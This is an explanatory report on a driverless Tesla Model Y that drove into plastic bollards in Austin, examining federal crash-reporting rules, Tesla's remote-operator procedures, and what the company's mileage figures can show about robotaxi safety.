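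The recall covered software in 1,212 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. The company had already fixed the problem with a software release that it installed across the fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. Its safety board decided on the recall on 1 May 2025, and Waymo filed the report on 12 May. But Government Technology's *After Minor Barrier Crashes, Waymo Recalled 1,200 Robotaxis* (2025) dated the recall to late 2024, when Waymo updated the cars.

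Waymo wrote that the new release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but it did not describe the software changes or give collision rates from before and after the release. The collision on 11 December 2024 happened while Waymo was still rolling out the update to its fleet, and it is unclear from the filing whether the car involved already had it.

The recall shows that lidar and prior maps do not guarantee that a car will avoid a barrier. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have prevented the Austin crash. A chain or gate may be open when a company maps a street and closed when a car arrives, so the car has to detect it on the spot. The Austin posts were a lasting part of the street, and prior maps record such features well.

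## How Tesla and regulators responded

Tesla, Elon Musk and Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, do not appear to have commented publicly on the crash. Electrek, TechRadar, Potter and Carscoops covered the video within days. None of their articles includes a company statement about the crash or mentions asking for one, and no later statement has surfaced.

Tesla's silence says little about how it viewed the crash. The Next Web noted that the company usually does not answer press questions.

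Most of these articles quote Elluswamy, but the quotations come from the earnings call of 22 July, 26 days before the video appeared, and are not a response to the crash. Elluswamy told investors on the call that Tesla's driverless cars had had "zero notable incidents". The Next Web pointed out that Tesla has never defined a notable incident, so it is unclear whether the company would count this one.

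### Which crashes companies must report

Federal rules can require Tesla to describe a crash to regulators even when it tells the press nothing. Under the Standing General Order, companies that make or operate automated vehicles must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which publishes most of what they report. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla opened its taxi service, and runs until April 2028.

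The Order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, "any property damage, injury, or fatality". A crash is reportable only if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the automated driving system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. The reporting deadline depends on the harm caused.

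| Result of a crash involving an automated driving system | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle towed away | Five calendar days after the company has notice |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the month after the company has notice |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object | 15th of the month after the company has notice |
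| Property damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the automated car | No report required |
| Contact with no actual or alleged damage or injury | Not a crash under the Order |

The $1,000 threshold therefore mainly exempts companies from reporting minor collisions in which another driver hits their car. If a company's own car hits something, the company must report even $50 of damage.

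"Notice" is also a broad term. A company has notice once it receives information about a crash from any source, including the vehicle's own data, a customer complaint or a media report, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

The terms were still current in the summer of 2026. *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), an NHTSA filing seeking to extend the reporting programme, restated them in May. It explains that the agency wants the less serious reports monthly, not quarterly, because companies can change their software over the air and an undetected defect could have serious consequences.

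### How the Order applies to bent plastic posts

The bollard crash meets most of the conditions. It happened at a public intersection, the Model Y was the only vehicle involved, and it struck an object. Either of the last two facts makes the $1,000 threshold irrelevant.

The automated driving system was probably engaged too, since nobody was in the driver's seat. If a remote employee took over to move the car out of the corner, the crash would still count as long as the software had been driving within the previous 30 seconds. Tesla has also reported its system as engaged in crashes where a remote employee was driving.

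The remaining question is whether the impact damaged anything. A flexible post that sprang back unmarked would not be damaged. The "scuffed plastic" that Potter guessed at would probably count, because the Order sets no minimum level of damage for this kind of crash. A scratch on the car might also count, since the definition does not specify whose property must be damaged. The Order also covers alleged damage, and Electrek's statement that the car had knocked down public street infrastructure is at least an allegation.

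Tesla very probably had to report the crash, but not within five days. No outlet reported an injury or an airbag deployment, and the car drove away. If Tesla first learned of the crash in August, its report was due by 15 September 2026. If the ride took place before August and Tesla learned of the crash from the car's data at the time, the deadline was earlier.

Tesla has reported contacts at least as slight as this one. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a Tesla filing, describes a car that touched "a thin metal chain" at a parking lot entrance. Tesla mentioned no damage to the chain or the car in the narrative, but filed the incident as property damage involving a fixed object. In August 2026, Tesla reported a car that touched a parked SUV at 0.40 mph.

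### Two press claims about reporting

Some coverage of Tesla's taxis suggests that companies must report every crash. Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents*, from 2025, said the Order requires companies to report crashes within five days of being notified. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* said more loosely that all self-driving companies "are supposed to report crashes".

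The idea that every crash must be reported is out of date. According to Roach, the previous version of the Order required reports of all crashes involving automated driving systems. The 2025 amendment narrowed that requirement, and NHTSA now tells users of its data that companies must report crashes with "certain property damage". The five-day deadline applies only to the more serious group. The narrower requirement has little effect on the bollard crash, which is not exempt if it damaged anything.

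Electrek made the opposite mistake in its August article when it wrote that adding the crash to the federal list was "Tesla's call to make". Legally, Tesla does not have that choice. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also refer the case to the Justice Department.

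Electrek had a point in practice, because Tesla holds the car's records and is the first to judge whether a post was damaged. NHTSA may never learn of a minor crash that a company doesn't report. This crash is harder to overlook because a passenger filmed it and several news sites covered it.

The agency had already opened an audit in August 2025 of crash reports that Tesla appeared to have filed late. NHTSA (2025) wrote that some had arrived in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The agency also planned to assess whether any earlier incidents were still missing from Tesla's reports. In a letter to the company, NHTSA listed the reports it thought might be late and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each incident, a question it could also ask about the bollard crash.

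### Tesla's redacted crash descriptions

Each report includes a narrative, a short written account of what happened. NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies can claim three items as confidential business information: the version of the automated driving software, whether the car was operating within the conditions its system is designed for, and the narrative. A company must mark the specific words it wants to withhold and justify the request separately. Under the Order, these requests should be "narrowly tailored".

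Tesla withheld its crash narratives completely. The public versions of its first three Robotaxi reports, from July 2025, gave the month, time, type of road and severity of injury. Other public fields showed a car's speed and basic movement, such as driving straight or backing up. But without the narrative, a reader could not tell how or why a crash had happened. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla was the only company in the market to hide the details of all its crashes. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, published theirs.

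Tesla's earlier narratives became public in May 2026. They described clipped mirrors, a collision with a dog that survived, and two crashes in which a remote employee was driving. Engadget's article on the release did not explain why Tesla changed its policy.

Tesla may have made the decision some weeks earlier. The tracking site Platform Aeronaut has a copy of Tesla's report on the September 2025 chain collision. This copy is a third version, which Tesla submitted in March 2026, and its narrative is readable.

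The change makes it much easier to look for the bollard crash. With the narratives hidden, an entry for a Model Y that struck a fixed object in Austin could have referred to a post, a pole or a parking gate. Readers can also use the narratives to correct the other fields. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found two reports in which the narrative mentioned a remote driver but the driver field did not.

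### The search for a federal report of the crash

No published report has been shown to describe the bollard crash, but the evidence does not rule one out. A matching report would describe a driverless Model Y in Austin, carrying at least one passenger, that hit posts or another fixed object while turning right or moving forward at low speed. Tesla's narratives often state who was on board. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces Tesla's account of a September 2026 crash in Dallas, in which a car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with "two riders present in the vehicle".

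The crash's absence from early copies of the federal data means little. When Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, a list built from that data, was copied on 1 September, it contained nothing later than July. Tesla still had two weeks to file monthly reports on crashes it had learned of in August.

In later data, Motorhead counted nine August crashes involving driverless Teslas, up from three a month between May and July. Lambert (2026) described two August crashes in detail in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, but neither matches the video.

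Report 13781-16679 is the closer of the two because it comes from Austin. A Model Y driving down an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster struck the dumpster at about 1 mph. In the other report, 13781-16678, from Dallas, a car stuck between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV touched the SUV as it moved forward. Neither car had passengers. In both reports, Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" as the driver or operator type.

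If Motorhead's nine reports include these two, seven August reports remain. One of them may describe the bollard incident, but nobody appears to have publicly linked any of them to it.

Lambert's article identified five Tesla crashes in the federal data in which a remote employee was driving, and the bollard crash was not among them. So if Tesla had reported the crash by then, it probably did not say that a remote employee was driving.

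The date of the ride is unknown, so the crash may also appear under a different month. According to Motorhead, the first driverless Tesla crashes in the data date from May 2026. A crash in June or July could be among the earlier reports, but one between late January and the end of April would be missing from the driverless crashes Motorhead counted. Even a confirmed match would not give the exact date, because the public data list only the month and time of day.

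It is not yet clear whether Tesla reported the crash. If it did not, it may have concluded that the posts and the car were undamaged, or it may have failed to file a required report. The car's records and an inspection of the corner could help show which.

### What Austin and Texas could do

The City of Austin tells residents that Texas cities cannot regulate autonomous vehicles, citing a state law that bars cities from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" related to the vehicles' operation. Austin therefore cannot suspend Tesla's service, limit the number of cars or require the company to map the city's curb extensions.

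The cars must still obey traffic laws. Carscoops called the turn in the video "illegal and dangerous", but no authority has publicly said the car broke the law, and none of the articles mentions a citation or quotes a city official.

Austin keeps a public log of incidents involving autonomous vehicles. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page, the entries come from city staff and Austin 311 requests. Staff update the log on Mondays but do not validate the reports, and they leave out incidents described only on social media. The bollard crash became known through Reddit, so it would be in the log only if someone had also reported it to the city.

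The same page directs residents to NHTSA's data for collision reports. In June 2026 it still listed a one-day deadline for some reports, a year after NHTSA had replaced it with the five-day deadline. Roach explains that companies had found the one-day rule burdensome because staff had to be available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days.

The state has more power than the city over Tesla's driverless service, which depends on authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation if it finds that a company's driverless cars endanger the public. A slow collision with plastic posts, in which nobody was hurt, would be a weak basis for suspending a whole service. The basis could be stronger if the department found a pattern, such as Tesla's cars regularly entering spaces reserved for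 pedestrians.

No public action by the department over the crash has come to light.

### NHTSA's response and the school-zone petition

NHTSA has not publicly commented on the bollard crash or announced an investigation of it. The agency does not need a crash report to act, because under the Order it can consider any information about a possible safety defect, including incidents that were not crashes.

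The agency has contacted Tesla on the basis of videos alone before. When the taxi service opened in June 2025, passengers posted clips of cars behaving erratically and possibly breaking traffic laws. The agency contacted Tesla the day after the opening, according to Fortune (2025), and said it would "take any necessary actions to protect road safety".

NHTSA may also have contacted Tesla privately about the bollards. Roach wrote that most companies approach NHTSA directly, outside the formal reporting process, immediately after learning of particularly noteworthy crashes. There is no evidence that Tesla did so here, and it would have had little reason to if it saw the crash as trivial.

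In the weeks after the video appeared, the agency did open two other inquiries that cover Tesla's taxis. One, opened in September, concerned whether the Cybercab complied with federal safety rules, according to CultureMap Austin's *Feds launch probe into Tesla's new steering-wheel-free taxis in Austin* (2026).

The other began with a petition that NHTSA received on 23 September 2026. The petitioner alleged that Tesla's taxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones, and linked to three videos as evidence. The agency opened review DP26010 on 9 October. Its one-page summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), lists no crashes, injuries or deaths.

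NHTSA's review DP26010 covers Cybercabs and Robotaxi Model Ys, the kind of car in the video, but it does not concern the bollards. Its summary does not mention posts, curb extensions or closed lanes. NHTSA estimated that about 1,000 vehicles were involved, far more than the 181 Teslas on the Texas register in mid-August, but the summary does not explain the figure.

The review also comes before any defect investigation. NHTSA is evaluating the allegations to decide whether to grant the petition. If it does, it would begin an investigation into the speeding claim, and only that investigation could lead it to seek a recall.

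## Whether a person was supervising or steering the car

Nobody has matched a federal report to the bollard crash, so there is no official account of who or what was controlling the car. A Tesla employee could have been in the taxi, in a car following it, or in one of the company's remote assistance centres. The video is good evidence that no employee was in the taxi, but it shows much less about whether one was following it or working remotely.

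### The safety monitor

The car almost certainly had no safety monitor on board. Austin monitors sat in the front passenger seat on city streets and in the driver's seat on trips that used highways. The video shows an empty driver's seat, and Electrek reported that the rider filmed from the front passenger seat. A monitor would have had to sit in the back, and no outlet has described Tesla putting monitors there.

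The camera's position is better evidence than the empty driver's seat of whether a person was supervising the car. TechRadar noted that no safety operator was behind the wheel, but that was also true of most monitored rides in Austin.

Some doubt remains because a rider in the back could get a similar view by holding a phone between the front seats. But no outlet reported seeing or hearing an employee in the video, and a monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene while the car stood among the posts.

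If the ride took place in August, the tracking data from that month also suggest that the car had no monitor. None of the 170 Austin rides that The Next Web described had one, and Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) added that social media posts supported the finding. These figures are irrelevant if the ride took place in the spring, when Tesla was still using both monitored and driverless cars.

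### Following cars

In January 2026, Tesla employees in other cars followed at least some of the new driverless taxis. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* described the employees' cars as black Teslas with safety monitors inside.

It is less clear what those employees could do. Joe Tegtmeyer, who filmed one of the rides, guessed that Tesla was using the second car "for validation". BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* said its occupants might be able to control the robotaxi remotely, but that nobody had officially confirmed the second car's purpose.

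No available report shows whether Tesla still used following cars in August. Following every taxi would have been easy in January, when one car gave driverless rides on the first day, but far more expensive by August, when at least 54 cars gave them. Tesla could still have followed a few of them, and a passenger filming the view ahead might not have captured a car behind.

### How a stuck Robotaxi gets help

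The best source on Tesla's remote staff is the company's letter of 26 March 2026 to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven autonomous vehicle companies about their remote operations. (Engadget's article on the unredacted crash reports dated this disclosure a year too early.) The first reply in the file on the senator's website is Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a self-driving truck company.

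Tesla's letter describes roughly this process:

1. The driving software or the rider asks for help. Riders can talk to an operator over a two-way audio link.
2. The request joins a queue, and Tesla's internal software assigns it to an operator. Operators cannot connect to cars at will.
3. The operator can advise the driving software or change the car's path. The operator can also reboot systems, change the destination, or "nudge" the car a short distance forward or backward at low speed.
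4. If nothing else works, the operator can drive the car directly, provided the software grants access. The maximum speed is 10 mph.
5. If remote driving fails too, a first responder or a Tesla field employee has to come and move the car.

Tesla wrote in one answer that remote driving could start while the car was moving at up to 2 mph, and in another that the car had to be stationary.

According to Tesla, operators watch a queue of requests and do not continuously supervise each car. If an operator was involved in the bollard crash, they probably joined after the car had stopped. The software almost certainly made the wrong turn into the corner by itself.

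### Remote assistance and remote driving

Motorhead explained that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of automated driving, separates remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person advises the car while its software keeps steering and braking, whereas a remote driver does the steering and braking.

Tesla lists a "nudge" separately from direct control, but has not explained whether the software still checks for obstacles during a nudge. If an operator nudged the Model Y into the posts, it is unclear whether the person or the software would have been driving.

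Delays in the connection matter much more for remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 27 centimetres at 2 mph. Either distance could be too much in a narrow gap between posts. Tesla gave Markey no figures for its own delays.

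Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they do not drive their cars remotely. Waymo's staff can suggest a path around an obstacle, but the company said its software can reject the suggestion. Zoox also said its software makes the final choice of path.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. An employee can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it out of a lane on a high-speed road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training. Tesla lets its operators go faster and does not limit them to moving stopped cars out of high-speed lanes.

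Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote operator gave the car incorrect information. Markey's office used the case to question the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote operators.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office said all seven companies gave that assurance, but it does not appear in Tesla's letter. Tesla mentioned limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the car's condition. These would not necessarily stop an operator from driving a car slowly into a plastic post.

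### Five crashes with a remote driver

Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving.

| Date | Place | Speed | Object hit | Situation before the operator took over | Operator type in Tesla's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | 8 mph | Metal fence | Stopped on a street and would not move forward | Not marked as remote |
| January 2026 | Austin | 9 mph | Construction barricade | Stopped after the monitor asked for help with navigation | "None" |
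| May 2026 | Houston | 2 mph | Tree stump | Stopped on a dead-end street | Remote |
| August 2026 | Dallas | 0.40 mph | Parked SUV | Stopped between the SUV and a concrete mixer truck | Remote |
| August 2026 | Austin | About 1 mph | Dumpster | Not stated | Remote |

The July 2025 crash was the only one with a reported injury. According to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, the operator steered the car left, up the curb and into a fence, and the safety monitor had "minor" injuries but did not go to hospital.

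Both *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* and Engadget say the monitor was behind the wheel in the first two crashes. In NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), Tesla says only that a monitor "was present" in the January crash. The monitor was more likely in the front passenger seat, since a monitor behind the wheel could presumably have driven the car without remote help.

The Houston case shows how loosely Tesla uses its terms. In NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), Tesla wrote that the car was "being supported remotely" and that a "remote assistance operator" was recovering it when it hit the stump. That could mean the operator was advising the software, but Tesla listed the type of driver as "Remote (Commercial / Test)". The stump was hidden on a grassy slope, so the operator may not have been able to see it through the car's cameras.

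Motorhead found that in four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. The exception is the Austin dumpster crash, where Tesla gave no reason for the takeover. The car in the bollard video had also stopped and seemed unable to get out, and Tesla's operators sometimes drive in that kind of situation.

Unlike the car in the video, none of the five cars had a passenger on board. Tesla told Markey that it may restrict what operators can do depending on a car's situation, but did not say whether having a passenger on board makes a difference. With only five cases, the absence of passengers could be chance.

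Markey had also asked each company to describe any crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla did not answer, although two of its five such crashes had happened by the date of its letter. It wrote that answering some of his other questions would reveal trade secrets. Waymo withheld its answer to the question about crashes on similar grounds.

### Why every reported takeover ended in a collision

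Lambert pointed out that in every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports, the car hit something. But companies file these reports only after crashes, so the data leave out takeovers that ended safely.

The federal data don't include the total number of times Tesla's operators took over driving, so the crash rate for takeovers can't be calculated from them. Five crashes would be one in every ten takeovers if there had been 50, but one in a thousand if there had been 5,000.

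Tesla does not disclose the total, and Electrek acknowledged in July that nobody could calculate a rate without it. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Tesla's figure would be especially useful because Tesla was the only one of the seven whose remote staff could drive a car at up to 10 mph.

Remote operators were driving in about 12% of the 43 Robotaxi crashes that Motorhead counted from July 2025 to September 2026. Tesla describes remote driving as a rare last resort, and the speed limit on it keeps the distances short. If remote driving is as rare as Tesla says, crashes are probably much more frequent per mile when an operator is driving than when the software is.

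Operators take over in awkward places, where any driver would be more likely to hit something. Three of the five collisions were at 2 mph or less, but a crash rate per mile would count them the same as collisions at full speed.

The same gap in the data affects the comparison with Waymo and Zoox. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that the two companies had filed since 2021, but those reports would not include remote driving that ended without a crash. The companies' own statements that their staff do not drive the cars are better evidence, and the crash reports are consistent with those statements.

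### Software alone or remote help

The car paused before it pushed through the posts, but it would have done so whether its software or a remote operator was looking for a path.

The length of the car's pause is only weak evidence of whether a person was supervising or steering. Carscoops described the pause as several seconds, and Waymo says its cars usually get an answer from remote staff within "a matter of seconds". If Tesla's staff are about as fast, an operator had time to approve a path, but less time to try other remedies before taking direct control, as Tesla's procedure requires. Electrek described the car as sitting there "for a while", which could mean a longer pause.

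The movements before the pause are also ambiguous. The car crept forward and backed up slightly, which could have been the software moving the car to free it or an operator nudging it in each direction.

The car could also have asked for help and then moved before anyone replied. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of its cars' requests for help before an employee replies. Tesla has not said how often this happens with its cars, or whether a car that has asked for help must wait for an answer.

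Direct remote driving is somewhat less likely than the alternatives, because Tesla calls it a last resort, the pause may have been too short for it, and all five known cases involved cars without passengers. There is no good reason to think that software acting alone is more likely than software acting on an operator's advice.

No outlet reported how fast the Model Y was going soon after it went through the posts. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph, so a higher speed would mean the software was driving again by then. It would not show who or what had driven the car through the posts.

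### The records that could settle the question

Tesla told Markey that it logs all remote actions throughout each session. The log for this ride would show whether the software acted alone or an operator connected to the car and, if one did, when they connected and which commands they sent.

If an operator did connect, investigators would also need the car's driving data to tell whether the operator advised the software or drove the car remotely. The data could show whether the steering and acceleration commands came from the software or the operator, and whether the software had already planned to go between the posts.

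Those records may be hard to get. Tesla says vehicle data are inaccessible unless there is a safety-critical event, the user consents, or the law requires access. A light collision with plastic posts might not count as safety-critical, but the passenger could consent, and NHTSA could ask for the records in an investigation.

A federal crash report would be less conclusive. If Tesla listed a remote driver in the report, that would be strong evidence that an employee was driving. A report that listed none would prove less, because Tesla did not mark the remote driver in two of the five known cases. The entry on the automated system's status would not help, since Tesla marked it "verified engaged" in all five.

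An operator who only approved a path might not appear in a crash report, because the software would still have been driving. Motorhead's count, published on 24 November and covering crashes through September, added no cases of remote driving to the five already known.

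## What Tesla's mileage can show about safety

Many articles about the bollard video contrasted it with a claim Tesla had made to investors less than four weeks earlier. According to Statementdog's transcript of the 22 July earnings call, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy said that the Robotaxi programme had "an impeccable safety record" and that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised in six cities with "zero notable incidents". He added, "Any reports have been of other actors impacting us when we were stationary."

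The claim reached a wide audience through articles such as Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Elluswamy also told investors that the record was "a huge validation" of Tesla's camera-based approach.

### What "notable" could mean

The claim was false if "notable" covered every reportable crash. Motorhead counted three driverless Tesla crashes in May 2026 and three in June. Tesla had until the middle of the following month to report the crashes it knew about, so NHTSA should have had most or all of the six reports before the call.

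The claim is also false if "notable" meant a crash that Tesla caused. In May, a Tesla in Dallas drove into a chain at 5 mph, and one in Houston hit a tree stump at 2 mph while an employee was driving it remotely. Neither crash involved another driver hitting a stationary Tesla, so Elluswamy's description of the reports was wrong. His description does fit the two June crashes that Alvarez described, and he may have been thinking only of the latest filing.

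The claim is strongest if "notable" meant a crash that injured someone. No known report describes an injury in a driverless Tesla before the call. Elon Musk used a similar standard on the call when he said Tesla was expanding as fast as it could without harming anyone, and ideally without running over a pet.

"Impeccable" is harder to defend because Elluswamy applied it to the whole programme, including the rides with safety monitors. Motorhead counted 19 crashes on those rides. Two caused injuries, and one of those involved a hospital visit.

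Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* answered the "zero notable incidents" claim by citing at least 17 crashes in government records. Those crashes happened on monitored rides, which the 380,000 miles do not include, so they count against the "impeccable" record but not against the claim about driverless cars.

### How much 380,000 miles can prove

Suppose that Tesla's driverless cars really had no serious crashes in 380,000 miles. A short run without a crash can be luck, and a standard formula shows how much luck it would take. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, then:

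chance of no crashes = e^(−miles driven ÷ average miles per crash)

A car that averages one crash per 127,000 miles would be expected to have three in 380,000 miles. Its chance of having none is about 5% (e^(−3), where e is about 2.718). So 380,000 crash-free miles rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate worse than one crash per 127,000 miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is the distance driven divided by three.

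The limit is the worst rate still reasonably consistent with the record. The true rate could be far better, but the mileage alone cannot show that it is.

Whether one crash per 127,000 miles would be good or bad depends on how often human drivers crash. A benchmark attributed to Tesla is one crash per 229,000 miles. A driver with that average would have a 19% chance of matching Tesla's claimed record of 380,000 miles without a crash. The record is also consistent with a car that crashes once per 127,000 miles, nearly twice as often as that driver.

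Tesla uses a different benchmark for major crashes, one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Particle News' *teslas fsd supervised fleet tops 10 billion miles hitting musks data target*, an automated digest of other reporting. At that rate, a driver would have a 56% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a major crash. So if "notable" meant "major", an average driver would match Tesla's reported result more often than not.

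Tesla would need about two million miles without a major crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars have major crashes less often than the average driver. Showing the same for deaths would take between 225 and 300 million miles without one. That range is based on a US average of one death per 75 to 100 million miles, calculated from Musk's figure of 30,000 to 40,000 road deaths a year and the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

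The formula also assumes that the cars' driving ability stays the same. Elluswamy told investors that the fleet was already running early builds of version 15 of the driving software, with about 40% of the planned improvements merged. If a new version drives differently, miles driven on the old one are weaker evidence of the new one's safety.

A distance of 380,000 miles was too short to justify the word "impeccable", let alone settle the argument over lidar and maps. Electrek noted that an average American drives further in a lifetime. But none of this shows that Tesla's cars were unsafe in July.

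### Driverless mileage after July

Tesla's mileage then rose steeply. On 3 September, Elluswamy announced that the cars had driven one million miles unsupervised, 620,000 more than six weeks earlier. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reported from Tesla's third-quarter results that the total was close to 3.2 million kilometres (nearly two million miles) by the end of September. So the fleet drove about as far in the last four weeks of September as in all the months before.

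The article calls the third-quarter figure an eightfold increase on the previous quarter. If both quarters' figures are running totals, Tesla had logged between 220,000 and 250,000 driverless miles by the end of June.

| Date (2026) | Total driverless miles | Average per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | 220,000 to 250,000 (implied) | – |
| 22 July | 380,000 | 40,000 to 50,000 |
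| 3 September | 1,000,000 | About 100,000 |
| End of September | Nearly 2,000,000 | About 250,000 |

The figures are consistent with one another. They imply growth of close to 20% a week, which is faster than the "more than 10%" Musk mentioned in July but not implausible for a fleet that was adding cars. The 620,000 miles come to about 14,400 a day, an average of under 100 miles for each of the roughly 150 driverless Teslas that Robotaxi Tracker listed in Texas in late August. A taxi can easily drive that far in a day.

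But all of the totals come from Tesla, which may not have counted the same thing each time. The Standard described the 380,000 miles as part of the 2.5 million that paying customers had travelled, while Elluswamy's September figure was for "unsupervised Robotaxi operation", which could include driving between rides. A reader commenting on Electrek's article suspected that Tesla had added test miles by the Cybercab. There is no evidence for this, but a broader definition would make the growth look faster than it was.

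The latest total is the hardest to interpret. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that on 2 December Tesla said its taxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Tesla did not say whether this included supervised driving. Driverless miles alone could have reached 10 million if they had kept growing by about 20% a week, but Tesla also had more than two million supervised miles by July that it could have included. The new total is of little use for judging safety until crash data for October and November can be matched to a clear mileage figure.

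### Whether the crash rate rose or fell

Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes from May to September 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. Over nearly two million miles, that is about one crash per 83,000 miles. A count this small can vary a lot by chance, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000.

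The mileage figures for Tesla's driverless cars do not support Motorhead's argument that the company's taxis were becoming less safe. Motorhead's reason was that crashes had risen faster than mileage. Tesla does not publish monthly mileage totals, but they can be estimated by assuming steady growth of about 20% a week.

| Period (2026) | Driverless crashes | Estimated driverless miles | Miles per crash |
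|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January to 31 July | 9 | 460,000 | 51,000 |
| August | 9 | 470,000 | 52,000 |
| September | 6 | 1,050,000 | 175,000 |

On these estimates, the fleet had as many crashes in August as in all the earlier months combined because it drove about as many miles in August as in those months. In September it drove more than twice as far as in August and had fewer crashes. The number of crashes rose after July, but the rate per mile probably fell by about half.

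The improvement may not be real. Even if the risk per mile had never changed, there was about an 8% chance that nine or more of the 24 crashes would happen in the period up to July, when the fleet drove less than a quarter of its miles. Some September crashes may also have been missing from the data. A month's total can apparently grow after it is first published, since Alvarez found two Tesla reports for June and Motorhead counted three in later data. And if Tesla began counting more kinds of driving after July, the rate would seem to fall even if the cars drove no better.

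The driverless cars do not seem to have done worse than the monitored ones. Particle News reports 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles for the Austin service, or one per 57,000 miles, with nearly all of that mileage from the period with monitors. But the two groups of cars drove in different months, in different cities and with different software, so the comparison cannot show how the monitors affected the crash rate.

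### Fault and speed

Tesla's defenders reasonably point out that a crash count includes crashes the robotaxi could not have avoided. In the June crash in Austin, a Tesla was waiting at a red light when an SUV changing lanes hit another car and then the Tesla. In Dallas, a parked vehicle reversed into a Tesla parked in an alley. Neither Tesla had a passenger, and no one was hurt.

Alvarez concluded that Tesla's taxis had gone a month without causing a crash. The filing supports this, but the driverless fleet was driving very little at the time, about 130,000 miles in June if the growth estimate holds that far back.

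Alvarez also said that when Tesla's taxis appear in the federal data, it is typically because another driver hit them. This claim is less convincing, because in at least six of the 17 crashes on monitored rides between July 2025 and March 2026, the Tesla itself hit a fixed object or a parked vehicle. Some of the others did follow the pattern Alvarez described, including rear-end collisions and a city bus that clipped a mirror. Remote employees were driving in two of the six, which matters for judging the software but not the service, since Tesla chose to have people drive its cars remotely.

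Fault also varies among the driverless crashes. In at least four of the 24, a Tesla ran into a chain, a stump, a parked SUV or a dumpster. Remote employees were driving in three of those. Determining fault in every crash would require reading all 24 narratives, which Tesla wrote, and judging what a careful driver would have done.

The 17 earlier crashes happened mostly at low speeds, with an average of 5.9 mph according to Alvarez. Low speed greatly reduces the harm a crash can do, and it is the best reason to think that Tesla's taxis have been less dangerous than the number of reports suggests. But the average is better evidence of where the cars crashed than of how they behave in fast traffic. A service can have many minor crashes in parking lots and still have driven too few miles on fast roads to reveal a rarer and more serious problem.

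The September crash in Dallas was faster, with the car hitting a pothole at about 29 mph. The Machine Record lists the injury as minor with hospitalisation, but Tesla reported only that one customer "alleged they sought medical care". This is probably the September crash that Motorhead described as requiring hospitalisation. If so, the evidence for a serious injury is weak, but Tesla could no longer say that nobody had reported being hurt in a driverless car.

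### Comparison with human drivers

The rate of one crash per 83,000 miles for Tesla's taxis cannot be compared directly with the human benchmark of one per 229,000, because the two figures count different things. They therefore do not show that the taxis crash almost three times as often as people.

Tesla's federal reports include one for a taxi that touched a parked SUV at 0.40 mph. Most people who scrape a post in a parking lot do not call the police, and many do not tell their insurer. Statistics built on police reports therefore miss a large share of minor human crashes, while federal robotaxi data include contacts that nobody would record if a person had been driving, so comparing the two makes robotaxis look worse.

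National crash rates for human drivers also include highways, which have relatively few crashes per mile. Tesla's taxis do much of their driving on city streets, which have more intersections, parked cars and pedestrians. A fair comparison would use the human crash rate on similar streets, which would be higher than the national average.

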